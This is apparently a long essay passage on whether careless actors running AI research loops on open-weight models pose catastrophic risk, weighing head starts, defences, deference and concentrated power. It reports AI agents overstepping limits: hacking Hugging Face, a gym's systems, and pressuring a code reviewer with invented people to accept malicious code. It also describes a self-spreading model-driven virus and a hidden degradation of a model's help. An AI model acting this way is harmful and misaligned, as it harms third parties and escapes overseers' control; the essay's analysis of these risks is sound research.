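AISI had a smaller incident later the same month. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters deliberately switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

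In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to think that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The activity went on for up to three days before AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then shut down all the runs within an hour.

### What these incidents mean for private loops

OpenAI and AISI had security staff, detailed records and the authority to stop everything at once. OpenAI still took more than a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face, and about two months to understand what its agents had been doing since May. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic and Meta found similar intrusions by their own models only after they went back and looked. Someone with a downloaded model, no monitoring and no security team would probably take longer to notice an attack,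 and might never find out.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about how often private loops would go wrong. Both organisations had told the agents to hack something, had turned off safeguards and had set some tasks that were impossible or seemed to be. Tuning a small model gives an agent much less reason to break into anything. OpenAI also found that its model was more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. The owner of an open-weight model could write similar instructions, though many would not think to.

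Scale also mattered. Together, OpenAI's agents did things that none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A hobbyist with a few agents could not reproduce that, but a start-up with 1,000 chips might.

A private user's agents might also be less capable, at least for now. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable hacking abilities soon. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months for cyber skills still holds, open-weight models would reach the level of those OpenAI was testing in July between November 2026 and February 2027.

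One case has already occurred in everyday use. According to the Center for AI Safety, a user asked an agent running in OpenClaw, a widely used harness, to book him into a gym class, and the agent hacked the gym's administrative system and interfered with the waiting list. The harm was trivial, but the user had not asked for anything illegal and no laboratory was supervising the agent.

Outsiders provided some of the oversight in both of the larger incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alert, and a volunteer stopped the malicious code. This is evidence against the strongest version of the premise that nothing outside laboratories stops a bad attempt, although AISI admits that the margin was narrow in several cases. How much defenders can rely on such luck, or on their own AI, depends partly on whether they stay ahead of attackers.

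### Programs built to spread and people who would try

An agent on a rented server is fairly easy to stop once someone finds it, because the hosting company can turn the server off. A program that moves between other people's machines would be harder to stop. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere have built a prototype, which Clark describes in *Import AI 467* as a self-sustaining computer virus. It runs an open-weight model on the computers it takes over and uses the model to plan how to reach more. AI companies could not cut it off, because it does not use their services.

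Clark puts the overall success rate of an attack at about 37%. The model was published in 2025 and fits on one data-centre chip, so better ones are now available. But the prototype relies on tools its creators wrote for it, including those it uses to copy itself, and it does not train models or improve itself. It shows that a skilled person could build a program that is very hard to recall, but not that a research loop could turn into one by accident.

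In 2023, a developer told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, which is evidence that somebody will try to use AI this way. It ran in Auto-GPT, an early open-source harness, without asking for approval. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, which later suspended its account. OpenAI could have ended the experiment at any time because ChaosGPT used its models, but it could not stop anyone who repeated the experiment with an open-weight model in this way.

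A capable agent might follow such an instruction even if its owner meant it as a joke. The skill and money required probably matter more than the owner's motive. Starting ChaosGPT took a few sentences and a little money, but a serious research loop takes skill and thousands of GPU-hours, and few people would put that much into a provocation.

### Who the reporting laws bind

Several governments now require AI companies to manage and report risks of this kind. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their own models (Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). It therefore applies to research loops inside a company such as OpenAI even if the resulting models are never released. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December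 2025, focuses on the same large companies and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Both laws target developers of very large models. SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with about one-seventeenth of that number of operations. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was well below $500 million. Some of the leading open-weight developers may therefore be exempt from the main duties, as may the people who download their models.

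The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Companies can voluntarily sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, partly because the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. The owner of a private research loop could presumably claim the same exemption.

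Someone who modifies a published model can become legally responsible for it in the EU, but the threshold is high. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5, that would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Running H100 chips at their theoretical top speed, a hobbyist with one would need about 60 years to reach the threshold, and a start-up with 1,000 would need about three weeks. The post-training that turns a general model into a better research agent usually takes far less computing.

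Ordinary criminal law applies to everyone. A person who sets an agent to break into a company can be prosecuted, and someone whose agent did so unprompted might at least have to pay for the damage. But the police would first have to find that person, and they would usually start looking only after the harm was done. Reporting duties are meant to give earlier warning, but extending them to millions of unidentified users would be difficult, so most proposals for new rules concentrate on the release of weights or on large amounts of computing power.

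## Whether a head start and better defences outweigh the worst actor

In worst-actor reasoning, safety is like a sea wall around an island where each resident maintains one stretch. If one resident neglects their stretch, the whole island floods, however well the others have built. Economists call this a weakest-link outcome. In a best-shot outcome, the most successful participant determines the result. For example, if several laboratories look for a vaccine, one success is enough even if the rest fail.

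The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew this distinction in 1983. If N people each contribute an amount xᵢ to something they all share, the amount X that everyone ends up with is

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, x_N)

for a weakest-link outcome and

X = max(x₁, x₂, …, x_N)

for a best-shot one. Economists had usually assumed a simple sum.

Many people who worry about AI think it is closer to the best-shot case. They expect the best-equipped developers to reach each danger first and then protect everyone from those who reach it later. If they are right, a careless person with a downloaded model matters little, just as a weak laboratory matters little when a stronger one develops the vaccine.

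In best-shot cases, people tend to wait for somebody else to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed that people shirk most in the best-shot case and least in the weakest-link case. A leading AI company that pays to defend everyone gets only part of the benefit, so it may defend too little. Good behaviour in the weakest-link case depends on people knowing that their own contribution matters, and someone who thinks a research loop is harmless has no such reason to take care.

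### Why the leaders might decide

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, ask who gains from such falling costs. They write a model's performance p as a function of i, the money its developer spends on computing for training:

p = f(i).

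As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, f rises. A given level of performance then costs less, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead as well, which they call the performance effect. In their example, a large developer gains a dangerous ability first, then a medium-sized company, then an individual. By then the large developer has abilities that neither of the others can match.

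A head start does not always help. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability until the public has the model. Some dangers may not need a large model. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons. Leaders can also run out of room for useful improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can gain very little there while everyone else catches up.

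The researchers who in 2024 called loss of control mainly a problem for laboratories assumed that the leading developers would, as usual, meet each danger first. A reply to *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* goes further. Its writer, who works on techniques for controlling AI, was not sure that every developer would use them. But the writer thought the world would be better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, had AI they could control, even if others built misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended). The controlled systems could defend against attacks by the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources and in research.

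Competition is also part of this reply. An escaped AI system would need chips and money, but better-equipped systems would already be using most of both. It might survive for a long time without ever becoming powerful.

All this assumes that the leaders can control their own AI. Pilz and colleagues point out that models that are hard to control would also be hard to use for defence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI was one of the best-equipped companies in the world at the time.

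### The exchange over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within about three years. Open-weight models play no part. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (2025), by the same writer as the earlier LessWrong post, objects to this omission.

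The objection starts from February 2028 in the scenario, when a closed model can plan the creation and release of mirror life. These organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, could destroy the biosphere. When the objection was written, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about a year, so by February 2029 anybody might be able to download a model with the same ability. The author asked how a rogue AI could be terrifying one year and not worth mentioning the next.

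Kokotajlo answered that a minor laboratory might publish such a model, though this was far from guaranteed. By then, an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the armed forces. Their unprecedented surveillance powers would probably let them discover any terrorist group building a biological weapon. If a group did release mirror life, they would know how to stop it or at least how to keep people safe. Kokotajlo said twice that he was not confident in this.

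Another reply defending the scenario says that a year during an intelligence explosion is "so long that it means irrelevance". When the critic asked for research to support this, the answer referred to the scenario's own forecasts of how fast AI would improve, so the claim is no better supported than those forecasts.

The defenders also thought that few groups wanted to build a devastating virus. One of them said that evidence of, say, ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise that a language model could supply would change their mind. This test is more useful than most in the debate because intelligence agencies might be able to find out whether such groups exist.

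*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (February 2026), by the same critic, argues that Kokotajlo's defence requires a system for monitoring most users of open models around the world, backed by military force and ready by about 2028. No country could impose such a system on the others by itself, even if it had the technology. Few AI leaders would openly support it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that even democracies could abuse large-scale surveillance with AI.

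The amount of surveillance needed for defence depends on the threat. A research loop that could run away probably needs at least 1,000 data-centre chips, and a government could look for those without watching every hobbyist. Someone who wants written instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory mistakes needs very little computing power, as a commenter on the first LessWrong post noted. Finding that person through their use of AI would require surveillance much closer to what the critic fears.

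Stopping rivals by force is also dangerous. One of the scenario's authors wrote that in the darker of its two endings, the leading side would realistically carry out first strikes on any terrorist groups and other companies that looked like real threats, though most would not look like threats. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of one state gaining a decisive lead could push its rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action. They also point out that the usual checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. Those checks would therefore not restrain a leader strong enough to stop every reckless actor.

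### How much a lag is worth

If the leaders advance at m times today's pace and their followers stay L months behind, the gap between them, in months of progress at today's pace, is

gap = m × L.

Epoch AI now estimates the lag at four months. At ten times today's pace, that would equal 40 months of today's progress, and the one-year lag in the exchange over *AI 2027* would equal ten years. Ten years ago, language models could barely write a coherent paragraph, so "irrelevance" fairly describes how a follower that far behind would do in a direct contest.

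A gap this large takes time to open. In Chan and colleagues' central case, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about a year and a half. Because progress is slower in the months before, followers four months behind at that point would be missing about 20 months of progress at today's pace, not 40.

The formula also assumes the followers speed up along with the leaders. They might do this by copying published methods, training on the output of the leaders' models or running good research loops themselves. Suppose the lag starts at four months, and the leaders run at ten times today's pace for a year and then stop.

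| What the followers do | Gap after the year, in months of today's progress | Time to catch up once the leaders stop |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the leaders four months later | 40 | 4 months |
| Advance at three times today's pace | 88 | About 29 months |
| Continue at today's pace | 112 | More than 9 years |

Recent experience looks most like the first row. METR thinks Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, yet the measured lags of open-weight models have stayed at a few months. But this evidence comes from a mild acceleration, mostly at one company. Leaders could give followers less to copy by not releasing their best models. The usual estimates of lag already leave out any time a closed model spends in internal use before release.

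The table also shows how soon the leaders would lose their head start by pausing. If they stopped today, followers who kept up the present pace would match them in four months. Followers who only copy would then slow down too, because they would have nothing left to copy, but those who do their own research would carry on and take the lead. Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers have the dangerous ability. Even if the leaders correctly judge a model to be uncontrollable and never use it, cheaper computing will eventually let somebody else build one.

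A shorter delay has the same effect, but weaker. If a developer has a four-month lead and spends three months testing a new model, it has one month left to use the model for defence. A head start therefore protects people least when the leaders are cautious, which is also when they are least likely to cause a disaster themselves.

Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 because of a similar problem. It had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other frontier developers did. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The reason resembles the company's June 2026 warning about a slowdown: if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this situation has not yet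 arisen, and a company that sells AI has a commercial reason to find the argument convincing. The argument also fits poorly with confidence in a head start, because it implies that the leaders can keep their lead only by taking risks they would otherwise avoid.

The critic of *AI 2027* sees a further danger in a slowdown. In the scenario's gentler ending, the leaders slow down to make their systems safe, which may well reduce the chance that they lose control. But engineered viruses and similar threats require less capable AI, so a slowdown would leave people exposed to them for longer before the powerful defensive systems arrived.

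The leaders also cannot always stop publishing in time after they discover a danger, because weights they have already published can gain abilities later. According to a commenter on the first LessWrong post, by February 2025 anyone could cheaply teach Meta's Llama 3 405B, released seven months earlier, to reason through problems step by step. If a future method turned ordinary models into capable AI researchers, it might also work on weights that people had downloaded a year earlier, which would make the lag behind the leaders shorter than anyone had measured.

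### Where defenders can keep up

A defender with better AI does not always win. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in computer security, where both are largely digital work. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time.

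The difference partly explains why the two sides in the *AI 2027* exchange didn't address each other's arguments. In a contest for chips, money or control of a network, being ahead is decisive, so a model 40 months behind is a weak opponent. But a virus designed with that model would be just as deadly as when the leaders could first have designed it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

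Even in computer security, defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that AI now finds flaws faster than people can fix them. The developer and every organisation that installs a repair have to test it, because a bad repair can be as disruptive as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Hospitals, ports and water companies tend to be slowest to fix flaws, since they have old systems and struggle to hire security staff. When skilled attackers were scarce, many of these organisations were safe mainly because nobody bothered to attack them.

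Finding a flaw is thus a best-shot problem, because one good model can do it for everybody. But a company with the best defensive AI cannot protect a hospital that has not installed the repair, so installation is closer to a weakest-link problem, at least where many organisations depend on one another.

A defence also has to hold in every field where a defeat would be disastrous. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that hostile AI could break the whole defence by winning in a single field, if that field was enough for a takeover. If there are five such fields and the defence has an independent 95% chance of holding in each, the chance that it holds in all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The post adds that defensive AI has to obey the law and hostile AI does not. It recommends several layers of imperfect defences, so that an attack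 that gets through one may fail at the next, but concludes that the overall balance is uncertain.

Nobody has had to defend against a runaway research loop, so the evidence on whether defences would work is indirect. The leaders would have a large advantage in speed and numbers, and the owners of rented chips could switch off a small actor's loop. The main weakness is that somebody has to notice the loop in time, and even OpenAI took over a week to notice its own agents' attack. A loop improving at ten times today's pace would make more than two months of today's progress during a week's delay.

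Laws may also slow the defenders down. Pilz and colleagues note that defensive AI might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for human approval. Protecting people from manipulation by AI might mean monitoring their private messages. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments may have to pay for such defences, because companies may not build them on their own initiative.

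### Adaptation buffers

Much of the useful defence does not involve using AI against AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that society should therefore reduce the harm an AI capability does once it has spread.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time available to prepare defences an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It is the period when the best models are ahead of those that everyone can get, so people know what malicious users will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her suggestions for computer security include training the staff of essential services and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, they include screening orders for synthetic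 DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

Toner thinks that trying to keep a dangerous ability from spreading permanently would fail, because each level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

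She sees two ways to lengthen a buffer: delaying the spread of an ability and forecasting it earlier. If F is how far ahead people can reliably forecast an ability, L is the lag before it becomes widely available and D is the time that the defences take, the time left over is

margin = F + L − D.

Suppose people can see an ability coming ten months ahead, open-weight models gain it four months after it first appears, and the defences take a year to build. The defences are then ready two months early. If AI improves ten times as fast, the warning shrinks to one month and, with the other two figures unchanged, the defences arrive seven months late. AI might also shorten the time needed to build defences, especially for software, but probably much less for vaccine factories and hospital computers. Toner herself is not very optimistic about the world's chances if several new threats arrive within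 a few years.

In April 2026 Anthropic created a buffer of this kind through Project Glasswing, a partnership that gave a small group of organisations its Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Ee and Kraprayoon, who had proposed a scheme like this a year earlier, put the lag of open-weight models at about eight months, which would have given the group until about December. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), most assessments suggest that China either has comparable models already or will have them in slightly under a year. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that in June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told company boards to act within months, not years.

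Defenders can also waste a head start. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to China's strict Covid-19 controls, which kept the virus out for about two years. China vaccinated too few elderly people in that time, and a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. The original Glasswing partners were mostly large American companies with strong security teams. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools that hospitals and utilities can use, and for engineers to install them. One American programme already spends over $40 million to find and repair flaws in hospital systems.

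Toner explicitly leaves loss of control out of her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals using new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Buffers are therefore a good reply to part of the worry about open-weight models, but a much weaker reply to the claim that a single runaway loop could harm everyone.

### When the worst actor decides

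A strong lead is not enough if nobody uses it to stop others. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a LessWrong post from August 2024, describes a scenario in which developers have learned to make AI do what its owner wants, but none of them tries to stop others from building more of it. The number of systems able to improve themselves keeps growing. Each new owner adds another chance of a reckless or malicious decision, so the risk accumulates even though every system obeys its owner.

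Whether the worst actor decides therefore depends on the danger and on what the leaders do about it.

| | The worst actor decides if | The worst actor does not decide if |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Small models or old weights are enough to cause the harm | The harm takes frontier-scale computing |
| The leaders' pace | The leaders have paused or used up their lead | The leaders are well ahead and still advancing |
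| Type of harm | An old method does as much damage as a new one | A weaker system loses to a stronger one |
| Spread of defences | Defences take longer than the lag | Defences are in place before the ability spreads |
| Enforcement | Nobody can find and stop a dangerous attempt | Somebody can, and is willing to |

Engineered viruses meet most of the conditions in the middle column. A runaway research loop meets fewer of them today, because it probably needs a lot of chips and the leaders are still advancing. It would meet more of them if small experiments proved to be enough, or if the leaders stopped while others went on.

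The right-hand column does not describe a safe world. If the leaders cannot control their own AI, it could cause a disaster before anyone with a downloaded model has the chance to.

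## Whether deferring to other actors would give better results

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a remedy for the unilateralist's curse that requires no surveillance or force. Under their principle of conformity, actors who want what is best for everyone should become less willing to take a step that any one of them could take alone. They should hold back just enough that, if everyone in the same position did so, such steps would no longer happen too often. Actors who could block a step alone should likewise become less willing to block it.

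### Three ways to apply the principle

The first method is to deliberate together. Actors who share their data and reasoning may find that one of them has overlooked a danger. Frontier developers can do this fairly easily, because they are few and know one another. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the open-weight developer Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary.

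Someone running a research loop on a downloaded model has no list of the other people doing the same. Asking for advice can also be risky, because describing an unusually effective loop to find out whether it is safe tells others how to reproduce it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people often still disagree even after a full briefing.

In the second method, which requires no communication, each actor sets a higher threshold for acting, as in the earlier example with 100 actors. In theory, sufficiently rational people would not disagree in the first place. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if such people start from the same assumptions and their conclusions are common knowledge among them, those conclusions must be identical. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people come close to this.

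The case for a higher threshold is also harder to apply to AI research because it assumes that everyone else has held back, so that one's own decision determines whether the research happens. AI developers usually assume that their rivals will go ahead anyway. In that case, there is no restraint by others to suggest that a developer has misjudged the danger. The developer need only consider the extra risk from its own loop, and if it thinks it is more careful than its rivals, it may believe that its loop makes the world safer.

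The third method is to let somebody else decide. Actors keep their own opinions but follow a shared rule, or in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would help, such as letting only the tallest actor decide. Suppose five actors could each take a step worth −1, with the same errors of judgement as in the earlier examples. If each follows its own judgement, the chance that somebody takes the step is 58%. If only the tallest decides, the chance is 16%, and with a majority vote it is 3%. A step worth +1 would still pass the vote 97% of the time. An actor who cannot arrange a vote can imagine one and go ahead only if most of the others would probably approve.

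A vote limited to people who are able to take a step excludes anyone who thought the step too dangerous to prepare for, which biases the result toward taking it. A poll of people running AI research loops would have this bias, because researchers who consider such loops reckless mostly don't build them.

Deference has worked among scientists at least once. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In September 2026 a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called for a similar arrangement in AI, a pacing framework that frontier laboratories would negotiate together and outsiders could verify. The framework would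 not cover people using downloaded models.

Deferring to national law also has a weakness. Without an international rule, the country most optimistic about a step is the most likely to allow it, so the curse recurs between countries.

### Why the principle mainly restrains careful actors

As with any advice to defer, actors who accept more risk for profit or want to cause harm have no reason to follow the principle. A well-meaning hobbyist who has never considered that a loop could be dangerous won't follow it either.

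Suppose 90 careful actors each run one loop with a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, and ten careless actors each run one with a 0.1% risk. The total risk is about 1.9%. If all the careful actors stop, the number of loops falls by 90%, but the risk falls only to about 1%. That is still a large improvement if the careful actors were contributing nothing else, but stopping could make things worse if their work was also producing the defences that would contain a careless actor's mistake.

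When Anthropic loosened its safety policy for a similar reason, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone, according to Fortune (2026). Kaplan later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which is consistent with that view because his objection to stopping alone does not apply to a joint slowdown.

In June 2026 Anthropic set out what a joint pause would require. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Checking would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Laboratories would be strongly tempted to cheat, because one that secretly carried on could take the lead.

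These conditions are hard for even a handful of companies to meet, and thousands of hobbyists and start-ups could not meet them. Small actors could therefore follow the principle only as a personal habit. This would prevent some honest mistakes, but the least cautious actors, who are the main concern here, mostly would not adopt it.

### The record of people who acted alone

Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly favour their principle. Much of what people now consider progress began with individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had deferred to an imagined vote among them.

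*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, builds on this concession. It points out that the 2013 version of the paper admitted that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church and give up his work on the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. The essay adds four more people:

- Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm
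- Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust
- Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands
- Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery

According to the essay, people who consider acting alone are already discouraged by things such as loyalty to their group, the threat of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way, and a general rule of deference would slow progress further. The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but argues that the dangers there are well known and that well-meaning individuals cause little of the trouble. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a particular step should argue from the specific harms of that step.

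These examples of people who acted alone are weaker evidence against the principle of deferring to others than they seem. The model behind the curse assumes that actors share a goal and differ only in their estimates of whether an action would serve it. Tubman and the slaveholders did not share a goal, and one commenter makes a similar point about Galileo and Ellsberg, whose opponents had other values or something to hide. Semmelweis fits the model better, but if he had been wrong about handwashing, doctors would only have lost some time. Petrov declined to pass on an alarm that could have led to nuclear war, so his example supports letting one person block an irreversible step. In AI research, that would support letting a single employee halt a dangerous automated research loop, but not letting one start it.

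Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm overall, the curse may still exist. In the past, strong pressure to obey authority probably produced too little independent action, and the curse would have partly corrected this. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so that pressure is weaker and the curse may do more harm.

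Armstrong takes a position between the two, and thinks institutions usually keep the curse under control. Many cities could afford to cool the planet with sulphates, but it seems very unlikely that one would do so over the rest of the world's objections, because countries settle such questions through long, tedious negotiations. Markets even depend on overconfidence, since most new ventures fail but society benefits from the few that succeed.

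In 2016, Armstrong made an exception for fields without effective safeguards, including future AI. Leaded petrol spread in the 1920s because governments had no effective way to control pollution. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous relied on ordinary safety checks that nobody had designed for a possible pandemic, such as internal reviews and the opinions of colleagues with similar priorities. AI has gained some regulation since 2016, though mainly for the largest developers.

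In a related reply, one commenter on the essay writes that if the inventor of the machine gun had not existed, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some future inventions could end human history. Another objects that people in every age could have said that their technology was different. This is fair, but a good record of acting alone would not prove much even if the present age were no different. Suppose that each time somebody acts alone, there is a 99.9% chance of gaining 1 and a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000. Each action loses about 9 on average, yet 100 such actions have about a 90% chance of producing only gains. And if the rare loss were human extinction, it could never appear in the record, because nobody would be left to write it down.

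History is therefore a good reason to reject deference as a general rule for research, but it is little guide to a research loop that could do irreversible harm to the whole world. Whether a particular loop could do that is a technical question. Most of the loops that people run today, such as tuning a small model overnight, almost certainly could not.

One commenter advised people to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan. Under this advice, people could argue for an unpopular experiment as forcefully as they liked, and would wait for others only before running one that nobody could undo.

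### Deference and concentrated power

If everyone else defers, the remaining decisions fall to a few AI companies and governments. That may be dangerous in itself.

In June 2026 Anthropic designed its Claude Fable 5 model to give less effective help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. In an explanation quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison 2026), the company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic and said this would avoid speeding up the actors most willing to break its terms of service. Anthropic was applying worst-actor reasoning to a closed model. It backed down after an outcry from researchers.

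Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, responded with the opposite proposal. If a laboratory has the best model and believes that self-improvement should slow down, it should bar itself from using that model for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", he wrote, and it would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard himself would prefer to open up research on self-improving AI and make it as democratic as possible, rather than slow it down. He objected that Anthropic had called for caution while keeping the advantage for itself.

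The proposal is a good test of a company's sincerity, but it would not stop the frontier from advancing for long. A rival slightly behind the leader could use the leader's model to build a better one. The rule would then stop the rival and let a third company overtake it. Progress would continue, with a different company leading each time and more people running advanced research loops. But the proposal does not require anyone to publish weights, because a laboratory could provide access to its model through its own servers and continue to monitor how it is used.

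Chan and colleagues share Howard's concern about power. They warn that people with secret access to a frontier system could use it to threaten institutions, for instance by persuading key decision-makers. A government that automated its main functions would need fewer people to cooperate in order to seize or keep power. A badly designed scheme to slow AI down might also be abused, by letting a government hold back every company except a favourite. Chan and colleagues think the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

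More than 200 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, made a similar case in a joint letter in July 2026. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), they argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Nvidia has an interest in open-weight models because it sells chips to people who run them, and Anthropic has an interest on the other side. Anthropic replied that it did not want to ban open weights, but that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo safety testing.

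The degree to which wider access would spread power depends largely on who has computing power. If a company with a million chips publishes its best model, a start-up with 1,000 chips can run equally capable agents, but the company can still run 1,000 times as many. Publication would do more to equalize power between large actors, such as two frontier developers or a government and a company it regulates.

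The danger from small actors' loops depends on the same condition. Publishing weights spreads both power and danger if research needs only small experiments, but much less of either if it needs frontier-scale computing. It is therefore hard to argue both that open weights would let ordinary people keep a giant company in check and that ordinary people's loops could never become dangerous. It is similarly hard for opponents of publication to argue that small loops could threaten the world but would do nothing to balance power.

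One effect can still occur without the other. Journalists and courts could use a capable model to examine what a government is doing without running a research loop. Chan and colleagues recommend giving citizens timely access to AI for such purposes. A company could offer this access through its own servers, but it could also withdraw the service or, as Anthropic briefly planned for one kind of request, weaken it without telling anyone. It couldn't do either to a model whose weights users had already downloaded.

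For deliberate misuse, Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks how quickly each group could get an equivalent model by other means, such as theft or a foreign release. If a group finds substitutes at a rate λ and the model would be worth q to it, then publishing the model raises the capability it can expect to have after t years by

gain = q × e^(−λt).

In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the model, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43. The chance of still being without one after a year is then 39% for an attacker and 50% for a defender. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it helps defenders more. But people who could not otherwise get such a model, including casual criminals, gain its full value. These rates are assumed rather than measured, and each release policy that Commey compares comes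 out best under some set of rates.

A start-up with an unsupervised research loop is more like the casual criminal in Commey's model than the sophisticated attacker, though it means no harm. Without published weights, it might be unable to run a comparable AI model unmonitored. Commey's model also includes a separate term for irreversible losses, which would outweigh any advantage to defenders if it were large enough.

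### When the least cautious actor is a laboratory

Much of the argument for restricting open-weight models assumes that laboratories are more careful than other actors. Jacob Coxon disputed this when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had grasped it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to be as responsible.

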